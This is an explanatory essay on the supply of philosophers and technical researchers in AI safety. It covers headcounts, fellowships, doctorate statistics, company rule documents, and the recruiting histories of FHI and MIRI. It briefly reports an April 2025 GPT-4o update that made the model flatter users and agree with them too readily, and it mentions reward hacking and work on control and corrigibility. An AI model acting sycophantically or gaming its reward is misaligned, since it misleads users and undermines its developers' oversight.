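# The supply of philosophers and of technical researchers for AI safety work

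## What philosophers and technical researchers do in AI safety, and what a shortage would mean

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. Most people in the field trained in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. But some of the field's questions are philosophical, such as what a system should value when people disagree about values, and what it would take for a machine to have goals. People in and around the field disagree about whether enough philosophers work on these questions.

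That disagreement is partly about facts, such as how many people do which work, and partly due to people using the word "shortage" for at least four different situations. Outsiders may also wonder what a philosopher would do at an organisation that builds or tests AI systems.

### The field and its terms

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends this broad definition, but also gives evidence that safety researchers often use the term more narrowly, to mean work on catastrophic risks from future systems. It quotes the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre, which defines AI safety as "an area of machine learning research". The choice of definition affects any claim about a shortage. If AI safety is part of machine learning, a philosopher who writes about moral disagreement doesn't count as working in the field, however useful the work is.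 The broad definition includes that philosopher, along with every scholar who studies bias or privacy in AI, so the supply of philosophers looks much larger.

Philosophy was part of AI safety from the start. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom it classes as philosophers, and to their arguments about machines far more capable than people. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into a technical agenda of five problems, including "reward hacking", where a system finds a way to score well without doing the task.

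Much of the field's current work is called "alignment". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values". It adds that scientists still mostly do not know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so in practice alignment research means getting AI to behave as intended. This leaves open whose intentions those are and what they should be. Value specification is the work of deciding and stating what a system should aim at or refuse, and whose values that reflects.

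Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe agency as, roughly, the ability to take sequences of actions towards longer-term goals without human supervision. A system that spends a day writing, testing and installing software has more of it than a chatbot that answers one question. Safety researchers care about agency because of an influential argument that systems with more of it are more likely to end up with goals that conflict with human flourishing. Philosophers have spent a great deal of time on whether this rough description captures what matters, or whether an agent must also have something like beliefs and desires.

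This work requires no licence or standard degree. Technical researchers usually start with a degree in computer science or mathematics, and often go on to a doctorate in machine learning, which some don't finish. They learn to train and debug models, which takes programming and a good grasp of linear algebra, probability and calculus. Many then join a fellowship, a supported programme of weeks or months in which newcomers do supervised research, before taking a post at a company, university or nonprofit.

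Philosophers can take versions of the same steps. Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* describes a nine-week summer programme in AI and data ethics for graduate students of ethics and philosophy of science, which could serve as the short course. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, created a fellowship for philosophers, arguing that the field's concepts are "still nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined" and that philosophers are particularly fit to clarify them. Some philosophers skip these steps and go straight to a job. University of Richmond's *Why Are Big AI Labs Hiring So Many Philosophers?* (2026) relays a report in *The Economist* that AI companies sometimes make philosophers an offer before they graduate, though this may have happened to only a handful of people.

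### One request to an assistant

Suppose a user asks a company's AI assistant to write an advertisement for a used car and to leave out that the brakes are failing. The omission could endanger the buyer, who isn't part of the conversation. The assistant talks to too many people for the company to rule on each such request, so the company has to decide in advance what the assistant should do, and then get the assistant to do it.

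Companies now publish general rules for handling conflicts like this one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes a nearly identical case in which a user wants help harming another person, so helping the user conflicts with avoiding harm. OpenAI handles these conflicts by ranking instructions. "Root" rules override everything else, followed by the company's system-level rules, instructions from developers who build products on the model, instructions from users, and default guidelines that context alone can override. The root rules are mostly prohibitions, for instance on causing direct physical harm or breaking the law. The model should therefore follow the seller's wish unless a higher-ranked rule or instruction forbids it.

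Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the corresponding document for Claude, relies more on judgement. It separates "principals", whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from people whose interests should count. The buyer is only in the second group. The document compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but will not violate the safety codes that protect others. It lists factors that affect how much weight a harm should get: how probable, severe and reversible it is, how many people it reaches, whether they consented, whether the same help is freely available elsewhere, and whether Claude causes the harm itself or assists a person who does. Anthropic also denies that refusing is automatically the safe choice, since an unhelpful answer has downsides too.

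Both documents depend on choices about how much risk to the buyer the seller's convenience can justify, whether it matters morally that the seller, and not the assistant, deceives the buyer in the end, and who should decide for a public that disagrees. These are questions of value that no experiment can settle. Casper and colleagues call human disagreement about how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", though they think there are principled ways of balancing different views, such as voting. Someone who has studied ethics or political philosophy will know the main answers to these questions and the standard objections to each, which saves a company from rediscovering them. Knowledge of the law helps too, because a legislature may already have dealt with sellers who hide defects.

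Other questions look like questions of value but depend on what a word means, such as whether the assistant is lying if it writes the advertisement. Anthropic wants Claude basically never to lie, but it applies that standard only to Claude's own sincere assertions, which do not include persuasive text that a user orders. On this definition the advertisement is not Claude's lie, and the case falls under harm avoidance, where Claude should weigh the harms against the benefits. If any false impression the assistant helps to create counted as its own deception, a nearly absolute rule would forbid the advertisement without any weighing, even though the concern for honesty is the same under both definitions.

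Questions of definition call for conceptual analysis, which means proposing a definition, looking for counterexamples, and then revising or abandoning the definition if it fails. Philosophers do this almost constantly. Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists do a formal version of it in agent foundations, where they ask what a goal, a belief or a decision is in an idealised agent.

Once the company has settled all this and written it down, someone still has to make the model behave accordingly. That means assembling training data, running the training, and testing the result on thousands of variations, such as a seller who mentions the brakes only in passing, or one who claims to be selling the car for scrap. This work requires programming, statistics and experimental design. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), who wrote Anthropic's constitution, separately thank the people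 who train Claude to understand and reflect it. OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully reflect its own specification.

### Where the skills mix

It can be hard to tell whether a failure in a model's behavior is philosophical or technical. One example is a case cited in *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' written rules. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's model GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even though OpenAI's specification already discouraged sycophancy. The company traced the change in part to an additional training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

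The fault may lie in the stated value as well as in the training. Whoever adds such a signal treats users' approval as a usable stand-in for what is good for them, and philosophers have long argued about that assumption. A philosopher might have objected, and so might an engineer who had seen approval ratings go wrong before.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes this point more generally, arguing that companies and alignment researchers "enact philosophy every day" when they choose training data, set up model architectures or run reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's outputs to train it towards those they prefer. The paper argues that this work takes its picture of human values from economics, mostly without saying so, and so narrows the range of values that anyone could align a system with. Casper and colleagues raise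 the related difficulty that people's preferences may be malleable, incomplete, or constructed on the spot. If so, an engineer trying to measure preferences more accurately may be trying to measure ones that people have not yet formed.

Philosophers also depend on technical researchers. Anthropic reports that training Claude on even narrow behaviour often has broad effects. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, which might teach the model that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A philosopher who doesn't know how models generalise from training could draft a rule for the car advertisement that reads well but has bad effects when a model is trained on it.

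Honesty is the clearest case of work that is both philosophical and technical. Casper and colleagues describe methods that examine a model's internal computations and can sometimes suggest what the model internally takes to be true. A researcher can then define dishonesty as asserting something contrary to what the model takes to be true, which distinguishes it from mere error. Researchers need the measurement to apply this definition, and they need some account of what it is for a model to believe anything to interpret the measurement.

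### Who counts as a philosopher

Philosophical training, meaning graduate study or equivalent research experience in philosophy, is easy to check from a curriculum vitae. Philosophical ability, meaning skill at the kinds of reasoning needed for the car advertisement, is harder to check. A person can have one without the other. A scholar with a doctorate on Kant might have nothing useful to offer the company, while an engineer with no philosophical training might quickly spot the problem with the definition of lying. Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, took his doctorate in machine learning, and his earlier projects include training language models to answer ethics questions. A count by degree would classify him only as a technical researcher.

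Anthropic similarly cares more about Claude's ethical practice than its ethical theorising. Its reason is that many agents with little interest in moral theory handle real situations wisely. That is plausible, but it only weakly supports the idea that a company can do without trained philosophers, because writing general guidance for millions of conversations looks much more like theory than handling one situation well does. It is an empirical question whether training in philosophy produces the relevant ability or whether people who already have it tend to choose philosophy.

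Many philosophers who study AI work not in AI safety but in AI ethics, a neighbouring field with its own conferences. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers with those of 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers came from that field's two largest conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the safety papers came from an earlier review, laboratories and individual researchers. The ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while the safety papers were mostly about anticipating risks from what AI systems can do. Both groups raised concerns about transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance.

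Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say their sample leaves out work on the ethics and philosophy of AI in other venues, where many philosophers publish, so it represents the two fields better than it represents the philosophers in them. The failing brakes could come up in either field. An ethicist might study the injury to the buyer, and a safety researcher might study whether the model keeps to its specification when a user pushes against it. Counts of the philosophers available could therefore differ widely, depending on whether they include AI ethics.

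### What "shortage" can mean

Someone who claims that AI safety is short of philosophers might mean any of the following.

- Unmet need: too few people work on important questions of value or definition, whether or not anyone would pay for the work.
- Unfilled demand: employers have posts for philosophers and cannot fill them.
- A missing route: people with philosophical training want to enter the field and find no way in, because they lack a course that would teach them enough about machine learning, or a supervisor, or a fellowship that takes philosophers.
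- A skills gap: the technical researchers already in the field lack the philosophical skill that their own work requires.

AI safety could have important work for philosophers, and philosophers who want to do it, but no jobs for them. Suppose a panel lists twenty important questions in AI safety that call for a philosopher and that nobody is studying. Suppose also that fifty people with doctorates in philosophy have written to safety organisations asking for work, but no organisation has a vacancy for a philosopher.

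There is clearly an unmet need. There is no unfilled demand, and an economist who looked only at the job market would see a surplus of fifty candidates. Whether a route is missing depends on what keeps those fifty from doing the work. If they could start on the questions tomorrow and lack only a salary, another training programme would add more candidates without producing progress on any of the twenty questions.

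Now suppose a donor pays for ten posts, on condition that every recruit can already run experiments on language models. If none of the fifty applicants can, all ten posts stay vacant. Demand is unfilled, and if no course teaches the applicants what they lack, a route is missing too. If the donor instead drops the condition and ten of the fifty start within a month, demand is satisfied. At one question per person, ten questions still have nobody working on them, so the need has only halved.

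Demand can also exceed need. A company might advertise five posts for philosophers to help make its product more polite, and fail to fill them, at a time when someone is already working on every important question.

None of these numbers measures the skills gap. The technical researchers in the story may quickly notice the assumptions behind a thumbs-up rating, or they may never think about them, and only a look at their work would settle which. If they never think about them, ten philosophers in a separate building will not help much. Either the philosophers would have to work close enough to the training to catch such decisions early, or the engineers would have to learn some philosophy.

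The evidence for each kind of shortage also differs. Vacancy lists and employer surveys are direct evidence of unfilled demand, and fellowship applications give some evidence about routes into the field. Unmet need depends on a judgement about which questions are important, so two people can agree on every headcount and still disagree about whether there is a shortage.

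## How many philosophers and how many technical researchers work in the field

Nobody has published a count of AI safety researchers by field of degree, so any figure for philosophers is a guess or an inference from something easier to count, such as the topics that organisations work on. The figures for technical researchers are better, though they depend a lot on which organisations the count includes.

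### Technical researchers

The most detailed count is by Stephen McAleese. In September 2025 he listed organisations that work on AI safety and estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. His totals were about 600 technical FTEs, which he later revised to 620, and about 500 non-technical FTEs. His first estimates, in 2022, were 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

McAleese assigned each technical organisation a single topic. His rows for active organisations add up to 624, slightly more than the total he gives.

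| Topic | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 210 | 34% |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations (testing what systems can and will do) | 100 | 16% |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 13% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| Control (limiting the harm an untrusted system can do) | 11 | 2% |
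| Alignment among several agents | 11 | 2% |
| Interdisciplinary research | 10 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
| Theoretical research | 4 | 1% |
| Value learning | 3 | under 1% |
| Other | 13 | 2% |

Agent foundations has eight FTEs at three small organisations. It had 18 until 2024, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which accounted for ten of them, was no longer on the technical list. Conceptual research, which clarifies the field's problems and arguments mainly by reasoning, also appears under theoretical research, interdisciplinary research and value learning. The four topics together have 25 FTEs, or 4% of the total.

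That 4% is a poor proxy for the share of philosophers, because McAleese recorded what organisations work on, not what their staff studied. Many people in agent foundations are mathematicians. He also puts all 40 of the FTEs he attributes to Anthropic under interpretability, so a philosopher who helps write the rules for Claude is either counted as an interpretability researcher or left out.

Philosophers may also be among the 489 non-technical FTEs. About 223 of these are in governance, 161 in organisations that McAleese labels "research", and 79 in advocacy. The research organisations include the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which has 25 FTEs. A member of its staff told McAleese that the centre covers a very broad range of ethics and humanities topics, and that perhaps a quarter of its work bears on the governance of highly advanced AI. A count limited to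 catastrophic risk would therefore include only about six of the 25, but a philosopher of AI is at least as likely to be among the other 19.

The total could be too high or too low. McAleese found organisations with ordinary web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. He gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group, ten FTEs, but a researcher there put the true figure at about 18. The researcher added that many Chinese groups are missing and that plenty of academics do safety work without belonging to any organisation that uses the label. The table also lists Apart Research, a nonprofit, twice, once with ten FTEs and once with 40, which looks like a mistake. The omissions probably outweigh the double entry. McAleese accepted that he had counted only people at AI safety organisations, as a proxy for the size of the field.

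### Philosophers

No comparable table exists for philosophers. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), guessed in 2025 that maybe 50 philosophers engage with effective altruism or AI safety. He gave the number in passing, without a list, while explaining to the researcher Wei Dai why so few philosophers work on alignment. He said that some of the 50, including himself, had only occasionally taken up questions relevant to AI, and that he thought others had left philosophy to work on alignment.

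*Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026), a list on Daily Nous, a news site for academic philosophers, gives some check on this. The site's editor named 13 people, and readers added about 20 more. Many of them are not doing AI safety under any definition. One models chip designs for ASML, a maker of chip-making machines, and another runs AI strategy for the government of Newfoundland and Labrador. Ord's 50 presumably include academics who have never worked with an AI firm and so wouldn't be on the list. The two groups overlap only partly, but they are about the same size, and neither gives any reason to think that hundreds of philosophers have been missed.

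Press reports in 2026 estimated that each AI company had fewer than ten philosophers. The estimate seems to come from a Business Insider report by Thibault Spirlet, which The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* also draws on. The Daily Nous list is consistent with it. The list names five philosophers at Anthropic, including one who announced his move in July 2026, and five at Google DeepMind. The list's editor suspected there were others at DeepMind, and The Week names one more. The list has nobody currently at OpenAI, but because it is informal, that may only mean that no reader knew of anyone there.

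The Week reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed the company employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it designed the rules for ChatGPT. If he meant people whom the company consulted, his claim and the press estimate could both be true, since a company could pay a hundred philosophers for contract work and still have fewer than ten on its staff. Some philosophers do short contracts of this kind. Samuel Elgin, a philosopher who commented on the Daily Nous list, described giving a model moral dilemmas, challenging the weak points of its answer, and reporting on how well it had reasoned to the company that paid him.

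### Why the obvious ratio misleads

Ord's figure of 50 philosophers counts people who engage with a set of ideas, while McAleese's figure of 620 technical FTEs measures full-time work, so the two are not directly comparable. Dividing one by the other gives one philosopher for every 12 or so technical researchers. If the 50 spend on average a fifth of their time on AI safety, they amount to ten FTEs, and the ratio becomes one to 62. Some of them may not work on AI, because Ord's guess also covers philosophers who engage with effective altruism, and many people in that movement work on global poverty or animal welfare.

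The two groups also overlap. A philosopher who works full time on alignment at a company may be counted among both the 50 philosophers and the 620 technical researchers. If 20 people are counted twice in this way, 600 of the technical researchers are not philosophers. This error is small compared with the difference in units. It would matter more if many philosophers had retrained, since someone with a doctorate in ethics who now runs experiments on language models is a philosopher by training and a technical researcher by occupation.

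Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared AI ethics and AI safety using a dataset of 3,550 papers, split almost evenly between the two fields. Counting both fields therefore gives about twice as many papers as counting safety alone. The even split is largely a result of where the two researchers looked, so it doesn't mean that the fields are equally large. Computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists publish on AI ethics as well as philosophers, so the number of papers can't be used to work out how many philosophers wrote them.

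Still, it would not take many to change the total. If AI ethics had as many full-time researchers as McAleese found in technical safety, and one in ten of them had philosophical training, that would add 62 philosophers, more than Ord's guess. Whether they would relieve a shortage depends on the work. A philosopher who has spent years on fairness in lending decisions may be well placed to help with value specification, but would have to learn agent foundations almost from scratch.

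### Newcomers

The number of people training for the field is now large compared with the number working in it. Most of them train through fellowships. According to a review of published material on AI safety hiring, compiled in late April 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to complete research fellowships that year. Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet a fair number have unfilled places.

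These figures are hard to reconcile with McAleese's, because a single year's fellows would be about twice as many as the roughly 1,100 people he counted, technical and non-technical together. MATS, a prominent research fellowship, reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If the same were true of all programmes, the 2026 fellows alone would add at least 1,600 people to the field. The mismatch probably has several causes. McAleese's count was a few months old and missed a good part of the field, some people do more than one fellowship, and MATS is likely better than most programmes at placing its fellows. Even so, many fellows will probably not find a post. The fellowship estimates rest on research that the reviewer had not yet published, so others cannot yet check them.

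There is no breakdown of these fellows by discipline, but the review shows that the programmes select strongly for research skills and that the large majority train people for technical work. The reviewer found only 15 to 20 fellowships in governance and policy, with graduates in the mid-hundreds each year.

The review's summary goes through five kinds of talent that might be scarce:

- technical researchers, where junior people are plentiful and the gap is in senior ones who could supervise them;
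- policy and governance staff, especially people who combine technical with policy skills;
- generalists who run operations or help to build the field;
- grantmakers, of whom there are only 30 to 60 in AI safety worldwide;
- leaders and founders, for whom the evidence is anecdotal.

The full text of the review doesn't mention philosophers. The reviewer worked from what organisations and individuals had published about hiring over about three years, much of it from MATS and from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. This omission is some evidence that employers who write about their hiring troubles have not had trouble finding philosophers, which suggests little unfilled demand. It is almost no evidence about whether the field needs more philosophers, because an organisation that has never thought of hiring one will not complain that it can't find one. The reviewer also warns that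 posts about hiring often mention a need for "research" talent without specifying the kind, so some of that need could be for conceptual researchers.

If organisations already have more junior researchers than they can supervise, a newly trained philosopher who also needs supervision would add to the shortage. A senior philosopher who could mentor others might not, but would still need to know enough about machine learning to judge their mentees' work.

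### What alignment researchers say is missing

Researchers may notice gaps that employers don't advertise. In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 people in effective altruism. More than 55% of the alignment researchers agreed at least somewhat that alignment should be a more multidisciplinary field. The researchers had expected their colleagues to be less supportive of the idea.

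AE Studio's respondents named disciplines in free-text answers rather than choosing from a list. When MATS asked which disciplines had come up, the company went back to the answers and reported cognitive psychology, neuroscience, game theory, behavioural science, ethics, law, sociology and philosophy. Several respondents had specifically mentioned epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. There was no tally, so philosophy's rank is unknown. In the one answer that AE Studio quoted as typical, the respondent complained that computer scientists who know little about human nature dominate the field, and asked for behavioural science and game theory.

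Other answers in the survey make the support for philosophy look weaker. The researchers thought that current work left large parts of the problem unaddressed, yet they were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability and least enthusiastic about theoretical approaches, including work on corrigible systems, which accept correction and shutdown. A good part of the sample seems to want more philosophers in the field while thinking that the kind of work philosophers would do is unpromising. AE Studio, which favours neglected approaches, suspects that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability partly because progress there is easier to measure and brings more prestige.

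The sample is also open to question. AE Studio recruited through posts on two online forums and promised a $40 donation for each eligible response. One person who gave up partway through the survey suspected that it mostly reached junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. This answers the worry about people with no real connection to the field, but the sample could still be mostly junior, since a year's experience is not much.

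### The pool outside the field

American universities awarded 438 doctorates in philosophy in 2024, up from 406 in 2021, so if AI safety has few philosophers, the reason is not that universities produce few. These are the latest figures in *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, which surveys everyone who earns a research doctorate in the United States. In 2024 universities also awarded 1,772 doctorates in computer science, 295 in artificial intelligence, and 220 in data mining and machine learning. The two specialised fields understate the technical supply, because many people who work on machine learning take their doctorate in plain computer science. Across all the computer and information sciences there were 2,595 new doctorates, about six for each one in philosophy.

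The United States alone thus produces as many new philosophy PhDs every six weeks as there are people in Ord's guess of 50. Philosophers look scarcer in AI safety than in universities, even on the generous assumption that all 50 work on it full time. The long-run trend in doctorates is less favourable. NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate* lists 554 doctorates in philosophy and religious studies in 1994 and 612 in 2024, after reaching 773 in between.

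Most of these people hope for academic posts, but there are too few for all of them. In June 2026 *The Economist* quoted the philosopher Luciano Floridi describing the loss of philosophers from university departments to AI companies as a haemorrhage. Brian Leiter called this nonsense in *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026), published on Leiter Reports, his widely read blog about the profession. He wrote that a handful of people are leaving, while philosophy still has far more doctorates than jobs. He also wished somebody had figures for how many philosophers the companies hire.

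There are better figures for universities. In *AI in the philosophy job market*, Lassiter (2026) searched for AI and related terms in the adverts on PhilJobs, the main site for academic philosophy posts in the English-speaking world. About 1% of adverts mentioned them in 2013 and 16% in 2025. From 2015 on, more than half of these posts were junior posts open to people who had just finished a doctorate. Lassiter used an AI model for the search and then checked samples of the results. He estimates that about 11% of the adverts he counted were unrelated to AI, and that about 2% of those he didn't count were related to it. He puts the overall uncertainty for any one year at 10 to 15%. If that is a proportion of the figure, the 2025 share is between about 14% and 18%.

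Some reported figures are higher. In Leiter Reports' *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads is as huge* (2026), Leiter cited Lassiter's analysis and wrote that more than 20% of adverts now mention AI. That figure appears to be for 2026 and so covers only part of the year. *AI and the Job Market for Philosophers*, a reply to Leiter, points out that the share rose between 2023 and 2025 because the total number of adverts fell, not because departments advertised more posts in AI, so a higher share may not mean more jobs.

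An advert that mentions AI may also be for a post outside AI safety, such as one in the ethics of medical algorithms or the philosophy of mind, or the department may want someone to teach a popular course. The editor of Daily Nous, introducing Lassiter's *AI in the Philosophy Job Market (guest post)*, cautioned that much of the activity is "catch-up", as the philosophy of AI draws level with other applied fields such as bioethics. Even so, the posts give philosophers a reason to learn about AI, which should in time enlarge the pool for AI safety work. For now, universities are competing with safety organisations for the few philosophers who already know the subject. Leiter thinks there are so few that the hiring boom will lead to many weak appointments.

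Far fewer philosophers could start work in AI safety tomorrow than are looking for work. Even those who specialise in AI may not meet employers' requirements. One reader of the Daily Nous list, about to finish a doctorate in AI ethics and governance, wrote that most openings he saw at AI firms required hands-on programming, which his training had not covered. He is only one person, but counts of doctorates or job adverts would not reveal this difficulty.

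## How the first institutes recruited: FHI and MIRI

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) were paying people to think about risks from AI well before most AI companies did, and they came to look for different kinds of people. FHI was part of Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy from 2005 to 2024. MIRI, a nonprofit founded in 2000, decided in its second decade that it mainly needed mathematicians. Both programmes have ended, though not because of a shortage of suitable people.

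### FHI inside a philosophy faculty

Nick Bostrom founded FHI with three years of initial funding from a donor, James Martin. Sandberg (2024), an insider, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the early institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Faculty members from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, so candidates had to offer work that ordinary academics would recognise. FHI produced 40 journal papers in its first 20 months or so, though Sandberg concedes that researchers may have written a fair number of them to meet grant requirements.

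AI became a main subject at FHI after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risks, which threaten humanity with extinction or the loss of its long-term potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and made contacts through conferences. Demis Hassabis spoke at one in January 2011, shortly after DeepMind was founded. A 2013 conference brought together philosophers and computer scientists, including Daniel Dennett and Stuart Russell.

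The work combined argument with formal modelling. FHI researchers developed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that systems with very different goals would have reason to seek the same means, such as resources. Others looked for ways to make a powerful system safe, such as confining it or making it corrigible. FHI and MIRI worked on some of the same problems, and Armstrong co-wrote a 2015 paper on corrigibility with Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others from MIRI.

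The success of *Superintelligence* brought FHI much more money. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI's job adverts drew plenty of applicants, but Sandberg writes that the candidates often seemed too focused on narrow topics and too uninterested in connecting their research with anyone else's. FHI responded in 2018 with the Research Scholars Programme, which let promising young researchers work at the institute for two years. That year it also began funding doctoral students elsewhere in Oxford, in subjects as varied as law, computer science and zoology. Just before the pandemic it had around 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors.

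FHI complained that its host faculty made it hard to hire anyone except philosophers. According to Sandberg, it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose home discipline belonged to another faculty, or anyone without a conventional academic career. FHI was well placed to recruit philosophers, but it lacked people, whatever their discipline, who wanted to work across several.

FHI also kept few of the people it hired. Contracts ran for two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that it offered extensions to about 30% of them. He defends this as the only way to take a chance on unusual people in a university that almost never dismisses anyone. That is reasonable from the employer's side, but a philosopher who joined had roughly a 70% chance of needing another job within three years, in a field that had very few.

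### MIRI and the turn to mathematics

MIRI did not have to satisfy a university faculty when it hired. By its own account, it spent the years from about 2006 to 2012 mostly trying to build communities interested in existential risk and clear thinking. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations.

A typical problem was stable self-modification. Suppose an AI system can rewrite itself, but will adopt a new version only if it can prove that the new version will pursue the same goals. The new version reasons by the same rules of logic, so the old one has to show that whatever those rules prove is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent logical system of this kind cannot prove in general that everything it proves is true. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff turned a simplified form of this difficulty into a mathematical problem in 2013. Making progress on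 it requires a lot of logic but no experience with neural networks. Some philosophers know enough logic, but mathematicians are more obvious recruits.

MIRI held workshops where mathematicians worked on such problems. One group, which included Patrick LaVictoire, studied "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's idea that two players who know they reason alike should cooperate, because each can expect the other to reach the same decision. The group replaced the players with computer programs that can read each other's code, which let it prove which programs would cooperate. Moshe Tennenholtz had done related work earlier.

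Some people doubted that this was a good use of talent. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* records an October 2013 meeting at which Holden Karnofsky, who would later direct much of the field's funding, told MIRI that he, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt often found its strategy bad. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. MIRI's work also hurt recruitment, because some newcomers concluded from it that they needed very advanced mathematics to contribute to alignment at all.

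Between 2017 and 2020 MIRI moved its main effort to research that needed more engineering, and its recruiting changed accordingly. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris says that at MIRI he taught at workshops on AI risk for technical people, interviewed engineers, and ran a program that gave people grants to study machine learning for three months, to help them move into AI safety work.

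### Muehlhauser's proposal to retrain philosophers

Luke Muehlhauser, who led MIRI when it turned to mathematics, criticised academic philosophy for preparing people badly for problems like MIRI's. He proposed a different kind of retraining, in which philosophers would learn probability, causal models and cognitive science.

Probability theory covers how strongly to believe something on partial evidence, a question that comes up far more often in AI safety than whether an argument is strictly valid. Causal models help people work out what would happen if a designer changed one part of a system. Cognitive science is relevant to philosophers' habit of testing definitions against their intuitions about cases, because an intuition that depends on the wording of the case is poor evidence.

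If Muehlhauser was right, universities could produce hundreds of philosophers a year and AI safety could still lack the ones it needs. The remedy would be a better course, probably a fairly short one for people who already have a doctorate. But the three subjects would help a philosopher much more with agent foundations than with value specification, and a syllabus that dropped moral philosophy to make room for statistics could leave the student worse at value specification.

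The grants Shlegeris ran went to machine learning, which was not one of Muehlhauser's three subjects, so they provide little evidence about whether Muehlhauser's proposal would have worked.

### From philosophy to mathematics to engineering

Muehlhauser wanted more mathematics because of how he thought hard questions get solved. MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* describes a sequence in which people clarify a vague question, then state it mathematically, then build something that uses the mathematics. Its main example is causation.

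Philosophers asked for centuries how anyone could learn that one thing causes another. Some argued that nobody could, and others that doing so always took an experiment. Those who kept working on the question gradually made the ideas involved more precise, including probability, correlation and the counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something else had been different.

In the 1990s, Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that data can sometimes reveal causes without an experiment. In an invented example, a yard holds 400 old cars, and a car fails to start if its battery is flat, its tank is empty, or both.

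| Battery | Tank | Cars | Starts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Full | 100 | Yes |
| Good | Empty | 100 | No |
| Flat | Full | 100 | No |
| Flat | Empty | 100 | No |

Half the cars in the yard with good batteries have empty tanks, and so do half the cars with flat batteries. Knowing the state of a car's battery therefore doesn't help us predict whether its tank is empty. But the two are related if we look only at the 300 cars that won't start. All 100 of those with a good battery have an empty tank, compared with 100 of the 200 with a flat battery.

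That pattern appears when two separate causes produce one effect. A chain of causes gives the opposite pattern. Suppose an empty tank stops a car from starting, and a car that won't start makes its owner late. Across all the cars in the yard, empty tanks and lateness then go together, but among the cars that won't start, knowing whether the tank is empty doesn't help predict whether the owner is late. Someone who had only the three columns of data, and didn't know what a battery was, could therefore conclude that the battery and the tank both affect starting, rather than starting affecting them.

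The inference assumes that no unmeasured factor influences several columns at once and that no influences cancel out exactly. Even then it doesn't always work. For example, the data show the same pattern of dependence whether A causes B and B causes C, or C causes B and B causes A.

Engineers then wrote software that applies tests like these to large sets of observations and infers causal relations in seconds. The software runs without a philosopher's help, which is much of the sequence's appeal. MIRI hoped to take the problems of safe AI through the same sequence, and judged that most of them were somewhere between philosophy and mathematics.

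### Whether formalising too early fixes the wrong concept

A mathematical definition can be precise and still fail to capture the idea it was meant to define. Once people have proved theorems about it, they have reason to keep it and may stop asking whether it fits that idea.

MIRI's own example is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. It gives a program of length *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more, and predicts by combining them all. MIRI reports that some very sophisticated thinkers have claimed that this solves the problem of induction, which is how past observations can justify expectations about the future. MIRI denies that it fully does. One difficulty is that no computer can carry out the method, so the predictor cannot be among the programs it considers. It has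 to treat the world as something outside itself, whereas a real AI system is part of the world it makes predictions about. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, two MIRI researchers, later made agents that are part of their own environment a central subject of the institute's work.

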